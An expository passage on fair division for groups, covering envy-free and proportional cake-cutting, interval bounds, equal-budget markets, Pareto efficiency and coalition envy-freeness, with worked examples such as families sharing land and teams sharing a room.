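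A visitor who enters by an outside door can therefore walk from room to room until they reach a room without a second door or leave by another outside door. They never enter the same room twice, because no room has more than two doors. Each walk that leads back outside uses two outside doors. Since the number of outside doors is odd, at least one walk ends in a room with only one door, and that room has all three labels.

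The vertices of this room are three nearly identical divisions, and in them Ada, Ben and Cleo choose three different pieces. Repeating the argument with smaller and smaller triangles gives a sequence of such rooms, and some subsequence converges to a single point. There are only six ways to match three people with three pieces, so one matching recurs infinitely often along the subsequence. Because preferences are closed, Ada, Ben and Cleo still prefer three different pieces at the limit point, so nobody envies anybody. The same walk through the rooms works for more people, with the triangle replaced by a simplex, its counterpart in higher dimensions.

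The proof can also be used as a procedure by choosing a fine grid and following the doors, asking people only about the divisions along the way. The final room gives a division that is envy-free up to a small shift of the cuts.

### Families that vote

Segal-Halevi and Nitzan apply the argument to k families by letting families own the vertices. Whenever the procedure reaches a vertex, the members of the family that owns it vote for their favorite of the k pieces, and the piece with the most votes becomes the label. No member votes for an empty piece, so the labels still follow Sperner's rules. The winning piece has at least 1/k of the votes. Each family can vote in only finitely many ways, so the sequence of shrinking rooms can be chosen so that every member votes the same way throughout. At the limit, each family gets a different piece, and at least 1/k of its members consider that piece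 the best.

This is a weak guarantee when there are many families. With ten families, up to nine tenths of each family's members may envy another family. But the example with separate hours shows that, once the families are large enough, no method that gives every family a single interval can guarantee that a larger fraction of each family will be free of envy.

### Two families

With two families, 1/k is one half, and the procedure becomes very simple. Suppose two teams of five divide a conference room's day, from 8:00 to 20:00, into an early and a late slot. Each member marks the time at which the day so far is worth as much to them as the rest of it:

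| Team | Marks | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 10:00, 11:00, **12:00**, 15:00, 17:00 | 12:00 |
| Blue | 9:00, 13:00, **14:00**, 16:00, 18:00 | 14:00 |

The early slot is worth at least half the day to everyone whose mark is at or before the cut, and the late slot is worth at least half to everyone whose mark is at or after it. Cutting at 13:00 and giving Red the early slot satisfies three members of Red and four of Blue. Any cut between the medians works, because at least half of Red have marks at or before 12:00 and at least half of Blue have marks at or after 14:00. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan noted in 2016 that the method needs at most one query per person. Proportionality and envy-freeness are equivalent for two groups, so the method applies to both.

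No single cut would satisfy all ten people. All of Red would accept the early slot only if it lasted until 17:00, and all of Blue would accept the late slot only if it began by 9:00. If the teams swapped slots, the early one would have to last until 18:00 and the late one would have to begin by 10:00. On the four-segment cake from the comparison of fairness standards, the two families' median marks are 0.96 and 2.7, the ends of the range that democratic fairness allowed.

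### Half of each family when there are more of them

For three or more families, one half is more than 1/k, so satisfying half of every family may take many intervals. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan use medians to limit the number. With three families of 100 people, for example, each person marks the point with 2/3 of the cake's value to its left, and each family takes the median of its members' marks. The first cut is at the middle of the three medians. The two families with the lower medians share the left part, and the third family gets the right part.

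At least half of the third family values its part at 1/3 or more. In each of the other two families, at least half of the members value the left part at 2/3 or more. The procedure chooses 50 such members from each of these two families and ignores the rest. It then divides the left part between the two groups so that every chosen member values their group's share at at least half of the left part. This is unanimous fairness for 100 people in two groups, which takes at most 99 cuts. The total is at most 100 cuts, or 101 intervals, while the lower bound for this case is 75.

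The table gives Segal-Halevi and Nitzan's general bounds on the number of intervals. The lower bounds come from families of equal size, and the upper bounds hold for families of any size.

| Families | Sometimes necessary | Enough for proportionality | Enough for envy-freeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | n/4 | n/2 | n/2 + 2 |
| 4 | n/3 | n/2 | n + 1 |
| 5 | 3n/8 | n − 2 | 3n/2 + 2 |

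Envy-freeness requires more intervals, as it does under unanimity, because all the chosen members on both sides of the first cut have to agree on how each side is divided. Nobody knows whether n/4 intervals are always enough for three families.

These numbers still grow with the population, so leaving half of each family dissatisfied reduces them only by a constant factor compared with unanimity. Three countries with a million citizens each might need 750,000 intervals. However, this worst case arises only if the citizens' wishes alternate along the whole cake, and neighbouring stretches of land will often appeal to the same people.

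### Five agents without Sperner's lemma

Median marks also lead to a new proof for single agents. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues obtained their algorithm for five agents in October 2026, over two days of interactions with OpenAI's ChatGPT 6 Astra. They then spent several weeks simplifying it and extracted from it a proof that connected envy-free shares exist for five agents. The proof uses no topology beyond the intermediate value theorem, by which a continuous quantity that changes from negative to positive must pass through zero.

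The idea is easiest to follow with three agents. Fix a cut at m and set aside the part X to the right of it. Each agent marks the point that splits the part to the left of m into two pieces she values equally, and the second cut goes at the median mark. Then at least two agents value the left piece at least as much as the right one, and at least two value the right piece at least as much as the left one. If any one agent leaves, the other two can therefore take one piece each without envying each other.

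Now let m move from the left end of the cake to the right end, with the second cut following it. At the start X is the whole cake and everyone prefers it, while at the end X is empty and everyone prefers one of the other pieces. At some position in between, nobody strictly prefers X to both other pieces, but at least one agent likes it as much as her favourite of the two. She takes X, and whoever she is, the other two can share the remaining pieces so that nobody envies anybody.

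With five agents, four pieces have to be acceptable to any four of the agents, and for some positions of m no such pieces fill the rest of the cake. The proof therefore allows two unassigned gaps, one on each side of m, at least one of which is always empty. The right gap serves as X. At the critical position some agent likes it as much as any other piece, so it cannot be empty. The left gap must then be empty, and the five remaining pieces make up the whole cake. Mackenzie and Suzuki independently found an algorithm for five agents, also through work with AI systems, and checked it with the proof assistant Lean.

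The argument does not carry over directly to five families that vote. It assumes that an agent who prefers a piece still prefers it when that piece grows and the others shrink. A family that chooses by plurality vote may violate this assumption even if every member satisfies it. Suppose a family's votes split 34, 33 and 33 over three pieces. If the first piece grows a little and the others shrink, two members may switch from the second piece to the third, which then wins by 35 votes to 34.

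### Groups formed after the preferences are known

So far the groups have been fixed in advance, as families and countries are. The obstacle disappears if the groups can be chosen, as when an employer assigns staff to shifts. In the conference-room example, the ten marks are at each full hour from 9:00 to 18:00. If the five people with the earliest marks form the early team and the others the late team, any cut between 13:00 and 14:00 satisfies everyone. With seven people in the early team and three in the late one, the cut falls between 15:00 and 16:00.

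Segal-Halevi and Suksompong proved a similar result for any number of groups. For any prescribed group sizes n_1, …, n_k that add up to n, the cake can be divided into k connected pieces and the agents sorted into groups of these sizes so that no agent prefers another group's piece. The proof assumes only that the agents are hungry and that their preferences are closed, so values need not be additive. In their example, 30 players want to use a public basketball court that holds ten at a time, and each has their own opinion about the best time of day. Under these assumptions, the manager can cut the day into three unbroken slots and assign ten players to each so that no player prefers another slot.

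In the proof, for any division of the day into 30 short pieces, pieces 1 to 10 form an early slot, 11 to 20 a middle slot and 21 to 30 a late slot, and each player picks the slot they prefer. A player who prefers the middle slot counts as choosing the longest of pieces 11 to 20, or each of the longest if several are tied. Dividing the day among 30 single players and then merging neighbouring pieces does not work, because player 7 may like the seventh piece better than any other single piece and yet prefer pieces 11 to 20 together to pieces 1 to 10.

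These artificial choices satisfy the conditions of the theorem for single agents. Nobody chooses an empty piece, because nobody chooses an empty slot and the longest piece of a nonempty slot is nonempty. The choices are also closed, because a piece that is the longest of its ten in every division of a convergent sequence is still at least as long as the other nine in the limit. The theorem then gives a division in which the 30 players choose 30 different pieces. The ten players who choose pieces 1 to 10 all prefer the early slot. In the same way, ten players prefer the middle slot and ten the late one.

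A player may also care about the size of the group. If 28 people come, the manager may plan an early group of eight and two later groups of ten, and a player who dislikes crowds can take this into account when choosing a slot. But if everyone wants to play with Alice, all the players in the other two groups will envy hers, whatever the slots. The theorem is therefore most useful when players are more or less interchangeable to one another. A similar theorem holds for goods that can't be split and are arranged in a row, such as offices along a corridor. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods with Variable Groups*, by Gölz, Igarashi and colleagues, guarantees connected shares in which dropping one good ends any envy.

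### When a finite protocol exists

For two groups, sorting people by their marks takes only one query per person, but it relies on monotone preferences, meaning that someone who prefers the early slot must still prefer it when it gets longer. *Cutting a Cake Fairly for Groups Revisited* (Segal-Halevi and Suksompong, 2023) drops this assumption. In its example, an employer rents a holiday cottage for two weeks and sends 20 employees there in two groups of ten. Some employees may not want to stay too long, so they may prefer the early slot when it lasts five days but not when it lasts nine.

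Without monotone preferences, a finite protocol exists for two groups exactly when one of the groups has a single member. If the first group is to have one member, each person reports the earliest cut at which they would be equally happy with either slot. For any earlier cut, they prefer the late slot. The protocol cuts at the earliest reported point and gives the early slot to the person who reported it. Everyone else prefers the late slot or is indifferent. If the second group is to have one member, the same method works from the other end.

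When both groups have two or more members, no finite number of queries is always enough. The proof imagines an opponent who makes up the preferences while the protocol is running. Each time the protocol queries somebody about a point, the opponent fixes everyone's preferences on a short stretch around it. Everybody else wants the same slot throughout the stretch, while the person queried switches slots within it, so that there are points of indifference to report. The stretches never cover the whole cake. When the protocol announces a cut, the opponent treats that point in the same way, so at least n − 1 people want the same slot there. The other slot needs at least two people, so at least one of them will be envious. A good cut still exists, because the opponent can let everybody switch from the late to the early slot at the same point inside one of the remaining gaps.

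Stromquist's impossibility theorem for single agents already rules out finite protocols for exact envy-freeness with three or more groups, even when preferences are monotone. *Envy-free division of multi-layered cakes* (Igarashi and Meunier, 2021) gives an approximate method for three groups of any prescribed sizes. It assumes monotone values that change by at most K times the change in a slot's length. The method takes on the order of n log²(K/ε) steps to find a division in which nobody prefers another group's slot by more than ε.

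The existence proof for the 30 basketball players uses a problem with 30 single agents. Mackenzie and Suzuki's lower bound shows that approximate envy-free division among so many agents can take a great many queries. Igarashi and Meunier's algorithm avoids this step. Two handover times determine the three slots, so the possible divisions form a two-dimensional set however many players there are. At each point of this set, the algorithm computes the fraction of players who want each slot. If one handover is fixed, moving the other can only attract players to the slot that grows, so a binary search can narrow the set to thinner and thinner strips. The algorithm doesn't need the last player's preferences, because whichever slot that player picks, the other 29 can fill the groups to ten each with no more than ε of envy.

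### Chores and mixed cakes

The existence theorem also holds for burdens. Suppose guards must secure a building at night in shifts, each with a prescribed number of guards, and every guard prefers an empty shift to any other. The construction with 30 short pieces fails here, because a short piece can be empty while the shift that contains it is not. Segal-Halevi and Suksompong divide the time off instead. With three shifts that last 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the night, the groups have 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 of the night off, a total of two nights. Halving these numbers gives 0.25, 0.35 and 0.4, which add up to 1, like the lengths of the pieces of a cake. Guards who want as short a shift as possible are hungry for time off, so the theorem for cakes applies.

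Some divisions of this new cake don't correspond to a real schedule, because one group would have more than a whole night off. In these cases, the proof defines every guard's preferences so that they want only pieces that amount to at least one whole night off. The cake is too small for three such pieces, so at least one group would have a piece that nobody wants. These divisions are not envy-free, so the envy-free division that the theorem provides is a real schedule.

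The theorem fails for a mixed cake, parts of which some people want and others would rather avoid. Segal-Halevi and Suksompong's example has five people and can be described using a cottage available from Monday to Friday. Each person cares about only one day. The first wants Monday, the second wants to avoid Tuesday, the third wants Wednesday, the fourth wants to avoid Thursday, and the fifth wants Friday. The cottage changes hands once, between a group of four and a group of one. As the handover moves from Monday to Friday, one person's preference switches from one slot to the other at noon each day, while the other four are split two and two. No more than three people ever prefer the same slot, so the group of four always contains someone who envies the fifth person.

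More cuts solve the problem, but the number needed may grow with the number of people. In the same pattern with n people, one of them on their own, at least n − 3 cuts are necessary. For two groups of any sizes, n − 1 cuts are always enough, because dividing exactly for n − 1 people and letting the last person choose works here too.

The counterexample needs lopsided group sizes, since with groups of three and two any handover time would work. More generally, Igarashi and Meunier proved that if the number of groups is a prime power and the group sizes differ by at most one, a connected envy-free division exists for any closed preferences, whether or not people like every part of the cake. If the number of groups is not a prime power, such as six, some preferences allow no connected envy-free division, even if every group has a single member.

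## Fairness combined with Pareto efficiency

An equal split, in which each of k groups gets 1/k of every good, is fair to every member but ignores their preferences. Suppose only Ana and Dora use the village hall, and each gets half of the mornings and half of the evenings, a bundle she values at 0.5. If Ana instead gets all the mornings and Dora all the evenings, Ana's value rises to 0.8 and Dora's to 0.7, and neither envies the other.

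An allocation is Pareto efficient if no other allocation is at least as good for every agent and better for at least one. The equal split of the hall is not Pareto efficient. Ana values a morning as much as four evenings, and Dora values it as much as three sevenths of an evening, so both gain if Dora gives Ana a morning for any number of evenings between those amounts. Such a trade exists whenever two single people hold some of both goods and value them in different ratios, so an equal split of two goods among single people is efficient only if they all value the goods in the same ratio.

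### Equal budgets

A market can remove the waste without creating envy. Suppose the three heirs, Ada, Ben and Cleo, each get 90 tokens that can only buy parts of the estate, and the money costs 80 tokens, the orchard 100 and the meadow 90. Ada gets 0.005 of value per token from both the money and the orchard, and much less from the meadow, so she buys all the money and a tenth of the orchard. Ben gets the most per token from the orchard and buys the other nine tenths. Cleo buys the meadow. All the tokens are spent and nothing is left over. This is the allocation that gave the heirs 0.45, 0.54 and 0.50.

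A competitive equilibrium from equal incomes is a set of prices and bundles in which everyone has the same budget, everyone buys the best bundle they can afford, and the goods are exactly used up. The resulting allocation is envy-free because everyone could have afforded anyone else's bundle but chose their own. It is also proportional because an equal share of every good costs exactly one budget, so everyone could have bought that share instead.

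To prove efficiency, suppose another allocation is at least as good for everyone and better for Ada. Her new bundle must cost more than 90 tokens, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least 90, because if it cost less, they could have spent the leftover tokens on something better. The new bundles would then cost more than 270 tokens in total, which is impossible because the whole estate costs exactly 270.

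According to Bade and Segal-Halevi, Duncan Foley used this market in 1967 to give the first proof that envy-free and efficient allocations exist. The proof requires preferences to be monotonic, meaning that more is better, and convex, meaning that if an agent prefers one bundle to another, she also prefers any mixture of the two to the worse one. Additive values meet both conditions. In 1985 Dietrich Weller proved the corresponding theorem for cakes, where the prices vary from point to point.

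Neither condition on the market is necessary. Varian's *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (1974) showed that envy-free and efficient allocations can exist even where no equilibrium does. Thomson's survey *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007) lists successively weaker assumptions that guarantee such allocations exist. Varian assumed that no two efficient allocations are equally good for every agent. Lars-Gunnar Svensson allowed several equally good allocations if they form a convex set, and Dimitrios Diamantaras allowed any set of them that can be shrunk continuously to a point.

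Without convexity, fairness and efficiency can conflict even with one good and two people. Suppose Dora shares the hall's hours with an actor who needs at least 60% of them to stage a play and has no use for less. If the actor gets 60% or more, Dora envies him. If Dora gets 60% or more, he envies her. If they split the hours so that each gets less than 60%, the actor can't use his share and Dora would gain from taking it, so the division is inefficient. Aziz, He and colleagues (2026) study such thresholds in *Fair Allocation of Divisible Goods under Non-Linear Valuations* and prove that with three or more goods it is NP-hard to decide whether an envy-free and efficient allocation exists. Lotteries can avoid the conflict when goods cannot be split. Cole and Tao (2019) prove in *On the Existence of Pareto Efficient and Envy-Free Allocations* that some lottery over allocations of such goods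 is always envy-free and efficient before the draw, whatever the agents' values for bundles, as long as any two agents may swap bundles.

For additive values, the equal-budget equilibria are exactly the allocations that maximise the product of the agents' values, which gives a convenient way to find them. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) recall this theorem, due to Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale in 1959, in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare*. For the heirs, the maximum product is 0.45 × 0.54 × 0.50, or about 0.12. For concave values in general, the equilibria and the product-maximising allocations can differ, and maximising the product guarantees only that each agent values her own bundle at least half as much as anyone else's.

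### Efficient and proportional for every member

When goods are divided among groups, a change is a Pareto improvement only if no member of any group loses. When all four people use the hall, the allocation in which Dora gives the choir two of her evenings is efficient. Carl and Dora have the same tastes but belong to different groups, so one can gain only if the other loses. Among the allocations that leave both at 0.5, this one is the best for Ana and Bela.

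Segal-Halevi and Nitzan prove that an efficient and unanimously proportional allocation always exists, for any number of groups and any entitlements. The equal split gives each member of each group at least 1/k, so at least one such allocation exists. For uniform goods, all the allocations with this property form a closed and bounded set of tables. The product of all n members' values is continuous, so it has a maximum on this set. No allocation can improve on this maximum, because it would also give everyone at least 1/k and would have a larger product. For a cake, the same argument works on the tables of values V_i(X_j), because Dubins and Spanier proved in 1961 that the set of all such tables is closed and bounded.

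Any quantity that rises with every member's value could replace the product. Maximising the plain sum turns the search into a linear programme when the goods are uniform. Efficiency also requires no additional split goods. This programme has one fewer unknown than the earlier one for proportionality alone, but if someone gets more than 1/k at an optimal corner, at most n − 1 members' inequalities hold with equality there. By the same counting, the groups then split at most n − 1 goods. If nobody gets more than 1/k at the maximum, all unanimously proportional allocations are equally good for everyone, including the earlier one with at most n − 1 split goods. The four couples can therefore divide their forty fields proportionally and efficiently while keeping at least 33 whole.

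Bade and Segal-Halevi reach the same conclusion for preferences that need not be additive or even convex. They set each member's utility for an equal share at 0 and choose the allocation that makes the smallest utility as large as possible. If several allocations tie, they compare the second-smallest utilities, then the third, and so on. The equal split gives everyone 0, so the smallest utility in the chosen allocation is at least 0 and everyone likes their bundle at least as much as an equal share. Any allocation that was better for one member and worse for nobody would rank higher, so the chosen allocation is Pareto efficient.

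Connectedness is harder to reconcile with efficiency than proportionality is. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan give an example with two individuals who want alternate stretches of the cake. If the cake is a twelve-hour day and one person wants only the odd hours and the other only the even ones, every efficient allocation has twelve intervals. With a single cut, they together get at most seven of the twelve hours they want. However, if some division into at most d intervals is unanimously proportional, then at least one such division is also efficient among all divisions into at most d intervals, because the possible positions of the cuts again form a closed and bounded set. The same result does not hold for envy-freeness, even when every group is a single person and every share has to be connected.

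### Two groups

With two groups and additive values, proportionality and envy-freeness are the same, so an efficient and unanimously envy-free allocation always exists. Bade and Segal-Halevi extend this existence result to all convex preferences. Take an efficient allocation that everyone likes at least as much as an equal share, and suppose that some member prefers the other group's bundle to her own. By convexity, she also prefers a half-and-half mixture of the two bundles to her own. But the two bundles together contain everything, so this mixture is the equal share, which contradicts the assumption that she likes her own bundle at least as much.

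The argument works only for two groups. With three, a mixture of a member's own bundle and the one she envies is no longer an equal share of all the goods, because the third group holds some of them.

### A couple and two single people

Three groups are enough for a counterexample. A couple, Alice and George, and two single people, Bob and Esther, divide two strips of land of nine hectares each, and the three groups must receive identical bundles. Bade and Segal-Halevi found this example for uniform goods, and Segal-Halevi and Nitzan use it for cakes.

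| Value per hectare | Group | North strip | South strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | couple | 1 | 1 |
| George | couple | 7 | 1 |
| Bob | single | 2 | 1 |
| Esther | single | 5 | 1 |

Suppose that nobody envies anybody. Let the couple have y hectares of the north strip and z of the south strip, and let Bob have y_B and z_B. Then

7y + z ≥ 7y_B + z_B (George does not envy Bob),

y + z ≥ y_B + z_B (Alice does not envy Bob),

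2y_B + z_B ≥ 2y + z (Bob does not envy the couple).

Adding George's inequality to Bob's cancels the z terms and gives 5y ≥ 5y_B, so y ≥ y_B. Adding Alice's to Bob's gives y_B ≥ y. Therefore y = y_B, and George's and Bob's inequalities then give z = z_B, so the couple and Bob hold identical bundles. Repeating the argument with Esther's coefficient of 5 in place of Bob's 2 gives 2y ≥ 2y_E and 4y_E ≥ 4y, so Esther's bundle is also identical to the couple's.

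An allocation that is both efficient and unanimously envy-free would use all the land and give each group three hectares of each strip. But Bob and Esther would both be better off if Bob gave Esther one hectare in the north for three in the south. He would lose 2 and gain 3, she would gain 5 and lose 3, and the couple's land would not change. Hence no allocation is both efficient and unanimously envy-free.

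The trade leaves the couple with three hectares of each strip, Bob with two in the north and six in the south, and Esther with four in the north:

| Value to | Couple's bundle | Bob's bundle | Esther's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| George | 24 | 20 | 28 |
| Bob | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Esther | 18 | 16 | 20 |

Bob and Esther are both better off, but now Alice envies Bob and George envies Esther. Keeping the couple free of envy therefore means forbidding a trade between two other people that takes nothing from the couple.

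### Tastes on either side

The proof uses only the order of the ratios. Bob's ratio of 2 and Esther's ratio of 5 both lie between Alice's 1 and George's 7, which forces the bundles to be identical. Identical bundles are inefficient because Bob's and Esther's ratios differ. Both conditions are necessary. If Bob and Esther had the same ratio, the equal split would be efficient, since they could not gain by trading with each other and no trade with the couple at that rate would suit both spouses.

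The conflict would also disappear if Bob's ratio were 1/2, which is outside the couple's range. The couple and Esther could each have 4.5 hectares in the north and 2 in the south, and Bob could have the other 5 in the south. Alice would value her bundle at 6.5 and Bob's at 5, Bob would value his at 5 and each of the others at 4.25, and nobody would envy anybody. The couple and Esther would hold identical bundles, but they could not agree on a trade because no rate that Esther would accept suits both Alice and George.

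With two goods, one can test efficiency by comparing such ranges. A group accepts a trade only if the rate suits all its members, so Alice and George reject every trade at a rate between one and seven hectares in the south for one in the north. Bade and Segal-Halevi state that an allocation in which every group holds some of both goods is efficient exactly when the ranges of all the groups have a rate in common. With strictly convex preferences, under which a mixture of two equally good bundles is better than either, the common rate may be an end of a range. With additive values, it must lie strictly inside the range of every group whose members disagree. For example, the equal split of the hall is inefficient because Carl and Dora have the same rate, which is an end of the choir's range, and trading at that rate leaves them no worse off and helps Ana and Bela.

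Even when the two people with the most extreme tastes belong to different couples, there may be no allocation that is both efficient and unanimously envy-free. Suppose the members of three couples value a hectare in the north at 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 4 and 6 hectares in the south. The person with ratio 2 lies between the members of the first couple, so in an envy-free allocation the first two couples must have identical bundles. The person with ratio 4 lies between the members of the second couple, so the third couple must have the same bundle too. This allocation is inefficient, because everyone in the first couple would give up a hectare in the north for three and a half in the south, and everyone in the third couple would make the opposite trade. If the same six people form couples with ratios 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, the ranges do not overlap. Bade and Segal-Halevi find that an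 efficient and unanimously envy-free allocation then exists, and they leave open how far this generalizes.

### Larger budgets for divided families

Equal budgets may not produce an efficient and unanimously envy-free allocation even where one exists. In Bade and Segal-Halevi's example, a couple and two single people again divide three units of each of two goods. The husband and one single person, Hugo, value a bundle of y and z units at y^(1/3) · z^(2/3), and the wife and the other single person, Wanda, value it at y^(2/3) · z^(1/3). These are Cobb-Douglas preferences, under which an agent spends a fixed fraction of the budget on each good.

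If all three households have the same budget, Hugo and Wanda buy different bundles, so the couple's bundle differs from at least one of theirs. If it differs from Hugo's, Hugo strictly prefers his own, because he could have afforded the couple's bundle and these preferences allow only one best affordable bundle. The husband has the same tastes as Hugo, so he envies him. Likewise, if the couple's bundle differs from Wanda's, the wife envies her. This holds however the couple decides what to buy.

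In the symmetric case, let both goods cost 1 per unit and each household have a budget of 2. Hugo buys 2/3 of a unit of the first good and 4/3 of the second, and Wanda buys 4/3 of the first and 2/3 of the second. If the couple buys one unit of each, both spouses value their bundle at 1, their proportional share, but each values one of the single people's bundles at about 1.058. In the envy-free and efficient allocation that Bade and Segal-Halevi compute, the couple gets 1.038 units of each good, which cost 2.076 at these prices, while each single person's bundle costs 1.962. The couple therefore needs a budget about 5.8% larger than a single person's.

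The extra budget can be much larger when tastes differ more. Bade and Segal-Halevi imagine one family that cares only about giving to charity, another that cares only about modern art, and a third with members of both kinds. To prevent envy, the third family must spend as much on charity as the first and as much on art as the second, so it needs twice the budget of either. By the same reasoning, a family of d people who each want a different good would need d times the budget of a family that wants only one of those goods.

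This compensates families for disagreement, regardless of their size. Budgets in proportion to size would not help, because Hugo and Wanda could each be a family of one hundred like-minded people, and the couple would then have the smallest budget. The compensation comes at the expense of the other households, just as Dora lost two of her evenings because of Carl's tastes. Whether this is fair depends on the kind of group, since it is easier to defend for children who did not choose their family than for members of a club who can leave. When the single people's tastes lie strictly between the spouses', as Bob's and Esther's do, no efficient and unanimously envy-free allocation exists, so no choice of budgets can help.

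### Weaker standards for envy

The allocation after Bob and Esther's trade still meets the collective standard because, although Alice would like Bob's bundle and George would like Esther's, the spouses do not agree about either. It is also efficient and unanimously proportional. Bade and Segal-Halevi prove that an allocation with all three properties exists for any number of groups if every member's preferences are strictly convex and no one is ever fully satisfied.

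Their proof uses a market with equal budgets in which each group buys the affordable bundle that is best for its least satisfied member, with utility again measured from an equal share:

- **Proportionality.** Each group can afford an equal share, so the least satisfied member is at least as well off as with an equal share.
- **Collective envy-freeness.** Suppose a group collectively preferred another group's bundle. By strict convexity, a mixture of the two bundles would be strictly better for every member than the group's own. It would also be affordable, so the group would have bought it.
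- **Efficiency.** Suppose another allocation helped someone and hurt nobody. By the same mixing argument, every group whose bundle changed would now have one that costs more than its budget, and the bundles together would cost more than all the goods.

On the two strips, with nine tokens for each group, a hectare costs two tokens in the north and one in the south. The couple buys three hectares of each, Esther buys four and a half in the north, and Bob buys the remaining one and a half in the north and six in the south. The theorem does not cover additive values directly, because they are not strictly convex, but almost the same guarantee holds if each group maximises its smallest value plus ε times its mean value. This score is an aggregator, and the equilibrium is then efficient and collectively envy-free, with each member getting a value of at least 1/k − ε.

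Judging a group's share by its least satisfied member matters. Bade and Segal-Halevi describe two couples who divide one unit each of two goods and always buy what the husband prefers. With equal budgets, one couple buys 0.9 of the first good and 0.1 of the second. The wife values this at about 0.37, less than the 0.5 she assigns to an equal share. In another example, with a couple and two single people, no efficient and unanimously proportional allocation is envy-free under the couple's aggregator, its way of weighing its members' wishes. Bade and Segal-Halevi conjecture that all three properties can be achieved together for every "sufficiently convex" aggregator, but so far they have proved it only for the one that ranks bundles first by the worst-off member's value.

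Collective envy-freeness can leave many people envious. Thomson reports a result, proved by Varian and by Allan Feldman and Alan Kirman in 1974, that in an efficient allocation among individuals, at least one person envies nobody. If everyone envied someone, some of them would form a circle in which each person envied the next, and passing the bundles around it would make everyone in it better off. The result fails for groups, because passing on a bundle also affects the other members. Suppose three couples hold one good each. Every husband values his own couple's good at 0.4, the next couple's at 0.5 and the remaining one at 0.1, and every wife values them at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Each couple's combined value is 0.8 for its own good and 0.6 for either of the others, so no allocation has a higher total value and this one is efficient. It is also unanimously proportional and collectively envy-free,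 yet all six people envy someone.

Average envy-freeness is compatible with efficiency for any number of groups. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan maximise the product of the values of the groups' representatives. The resulting division is envy-free among the representatives, as it would be among individuals. It is also efficient for all the members, because a change that made one member better off and none worse off would raise the product. In the two-strip example, the couple and Esther each get half of the north strip and Bob gets all of the south. George values the couple's share at about 44% of the total, but Alice values it at only 25% and would much rather have Bob's land.

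### Half of each group

By the unanimous result, efficiency and half-democratic envy-freeness are always compatible for two groups. They are also compatible if no group has more than two members. To prove this, one can choose one member from each group and find an equal-budget equilibrium for the chosen members alone. If the resulting allocation isn't efficient for everyone, it can be replaced by an efficient Pareto improvement. The chosen members cannot gain from the change, because the equilibrium was already efficient among them, so each gets a bundle just as good as before. None of these bundles can cost less than the budget, and together they cost the sum of the budgets, so each costs exactly the budget. Each chosen member could therefore afford any other group's bundle and envies no other group. For larger groups, the same argument guarantees only one envy-free member per group.

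Segal-Halevi and Nitzan prove that when there are five or more groups, an efficient and half-democratically envy-free allocation may not exist. Their example has a family of three and four single people. The family members value a hectare in the north as much as 1/4, 1 and 4 hectares in the south, and the single people value it as much as 1/3, 1/2, 2 and 3. A half-democratically envy-free allocation must leave all four single people and at least two family members without envy.

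Suppose these two are the members with ratios 1/4 and 1. The single people with ratios 1/3 and 1/2 lie between them, so both hold the same bundle as the family. If that bundle contains land in both strips, the two single people can both gain by trading, so the allocation is not efficient. If it contains only southern land, the family and these two single people each have at most a third of the south strip. The family member with ratio 1 values both strips equally and does not envy the other two single people, so neither of those two has more than a third of the north strip. At least a third of that strip is then unused, which is not efficient either. The same argument with the strips reversed covers a bundle with only northern land.

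If the satisfied members have ratios 1 and 4, the same argument applies to the single people with ratios 2 and 3. If they have ratios 1/4 and 4, the ratios of all four single people lie between theirs, so all five bundles must be identical, and the single people can trade.

Nobody seems to know whether a fair and Pareto-efficient allocation always exists for three or four groups when at least one has three or more members. The counterexample with the family of three needs two single people on each side of the middle member. With four groups there are at most three single people, so one side has at most one, and the family can rely on the two members on that side. The counterexample therefore fails, but this does not prove that a suitable allocation always exists. Segal-Halevi and Nitzan left the question open in 2019, and Bade and Segal-Halevi left the version for general preferences to further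 study in 2020. More recent work on groups, including that of Gölz and Yaghoubizade and of Dupré la Tour, has concentrated on goods that cannot be split.

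## Groups whose members keep separate shares

The members of a group can share a garden or a rehearsal hall, but not money or food, because what one person spends or eats is lost to the others. When each agent keeps a separate share, a group is just a set of agents, and the question is whether one set has done worse than another. *Group Fairness for the Allocation of Indivisible Goods* (Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) describes a manager who assigns interns, conference rooms and machine time to employees. She may want no business team to envy another, the women not to envy the men, and people in one location not to envy those in another. These groups overlap, so this branch of the theory compares all sets of agents instead of a fixed list of groups.

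### Coalition envy-freeness

Suppose each agent i holds a bundle X_i. Take two sets of agents, S and T, that have the same number of members and may overlap or even coincide. S envies T if the members of S could divide the goods held by T into new bundles Y_i, one for each i in S, such that

V_i(Y_i) ≥ V_i(X_i) for every i in S,

with a strict inequality for at least one member. An allocation is coalition envy-free if no set envies another set of the same size. Karl Vind and Hal Varian studied this criterion in the early 1970s, and many authors call it group envy-freeness.

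If S and T each contain one agent, the condition is ordinary envy-freeness. If both contain all agents, it is Pareto efficiency, because the members of S can then redistribute all the goods. Sets of intermediate size add further requirements. For example, suppose four people use the village hall separately. Mia wants only mornings, Otto wants only evenings, and Pia and Rolf value every slot equally.

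| | Mornings | Evenings | Slots of use to the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Otto | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Pia | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rolf | 2 | 2 | 4 |

No individual envies another. Mia, for instance, would have only two useful slots if she held Pia's share. The allocation is also efficient, because all 14 slots are useful to their holders, so one person can gain only if another loses. But Mia and Otto as a group envy Pia and Rolf, who hold four mornings and four evenings. With those slots, Mia and Otto would each have four useful slots instead of three.

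### Why equal budgets prevent it

For divisible goods, a coalition envy-free allocation exists because every equal-budget equilibrium is coalition envy-free. The proof is nearly the same as the one for efficiency. Let everyone have a budget of b tokens, and suppose that groups S and T have s members each and that S could divide T's goods so that Mia gains and no other member of S loses.

As in that proof, Mia's new bundle must cost more than b, and every other member's must cost at least b, since otherwise that member could have bought it and had tokens left over. The new bundles therefore cost more than s·b in total. But they consist of the goods that the s members of T bought, which cost at most s·b, which is a contradiction.

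The argument assumes that agents always want more of something, so that leftover tokens are useful. It does not assume convex preferences, although the usual proof that an equilibrium exists assumes that preferences are convex, continuous and monotone.

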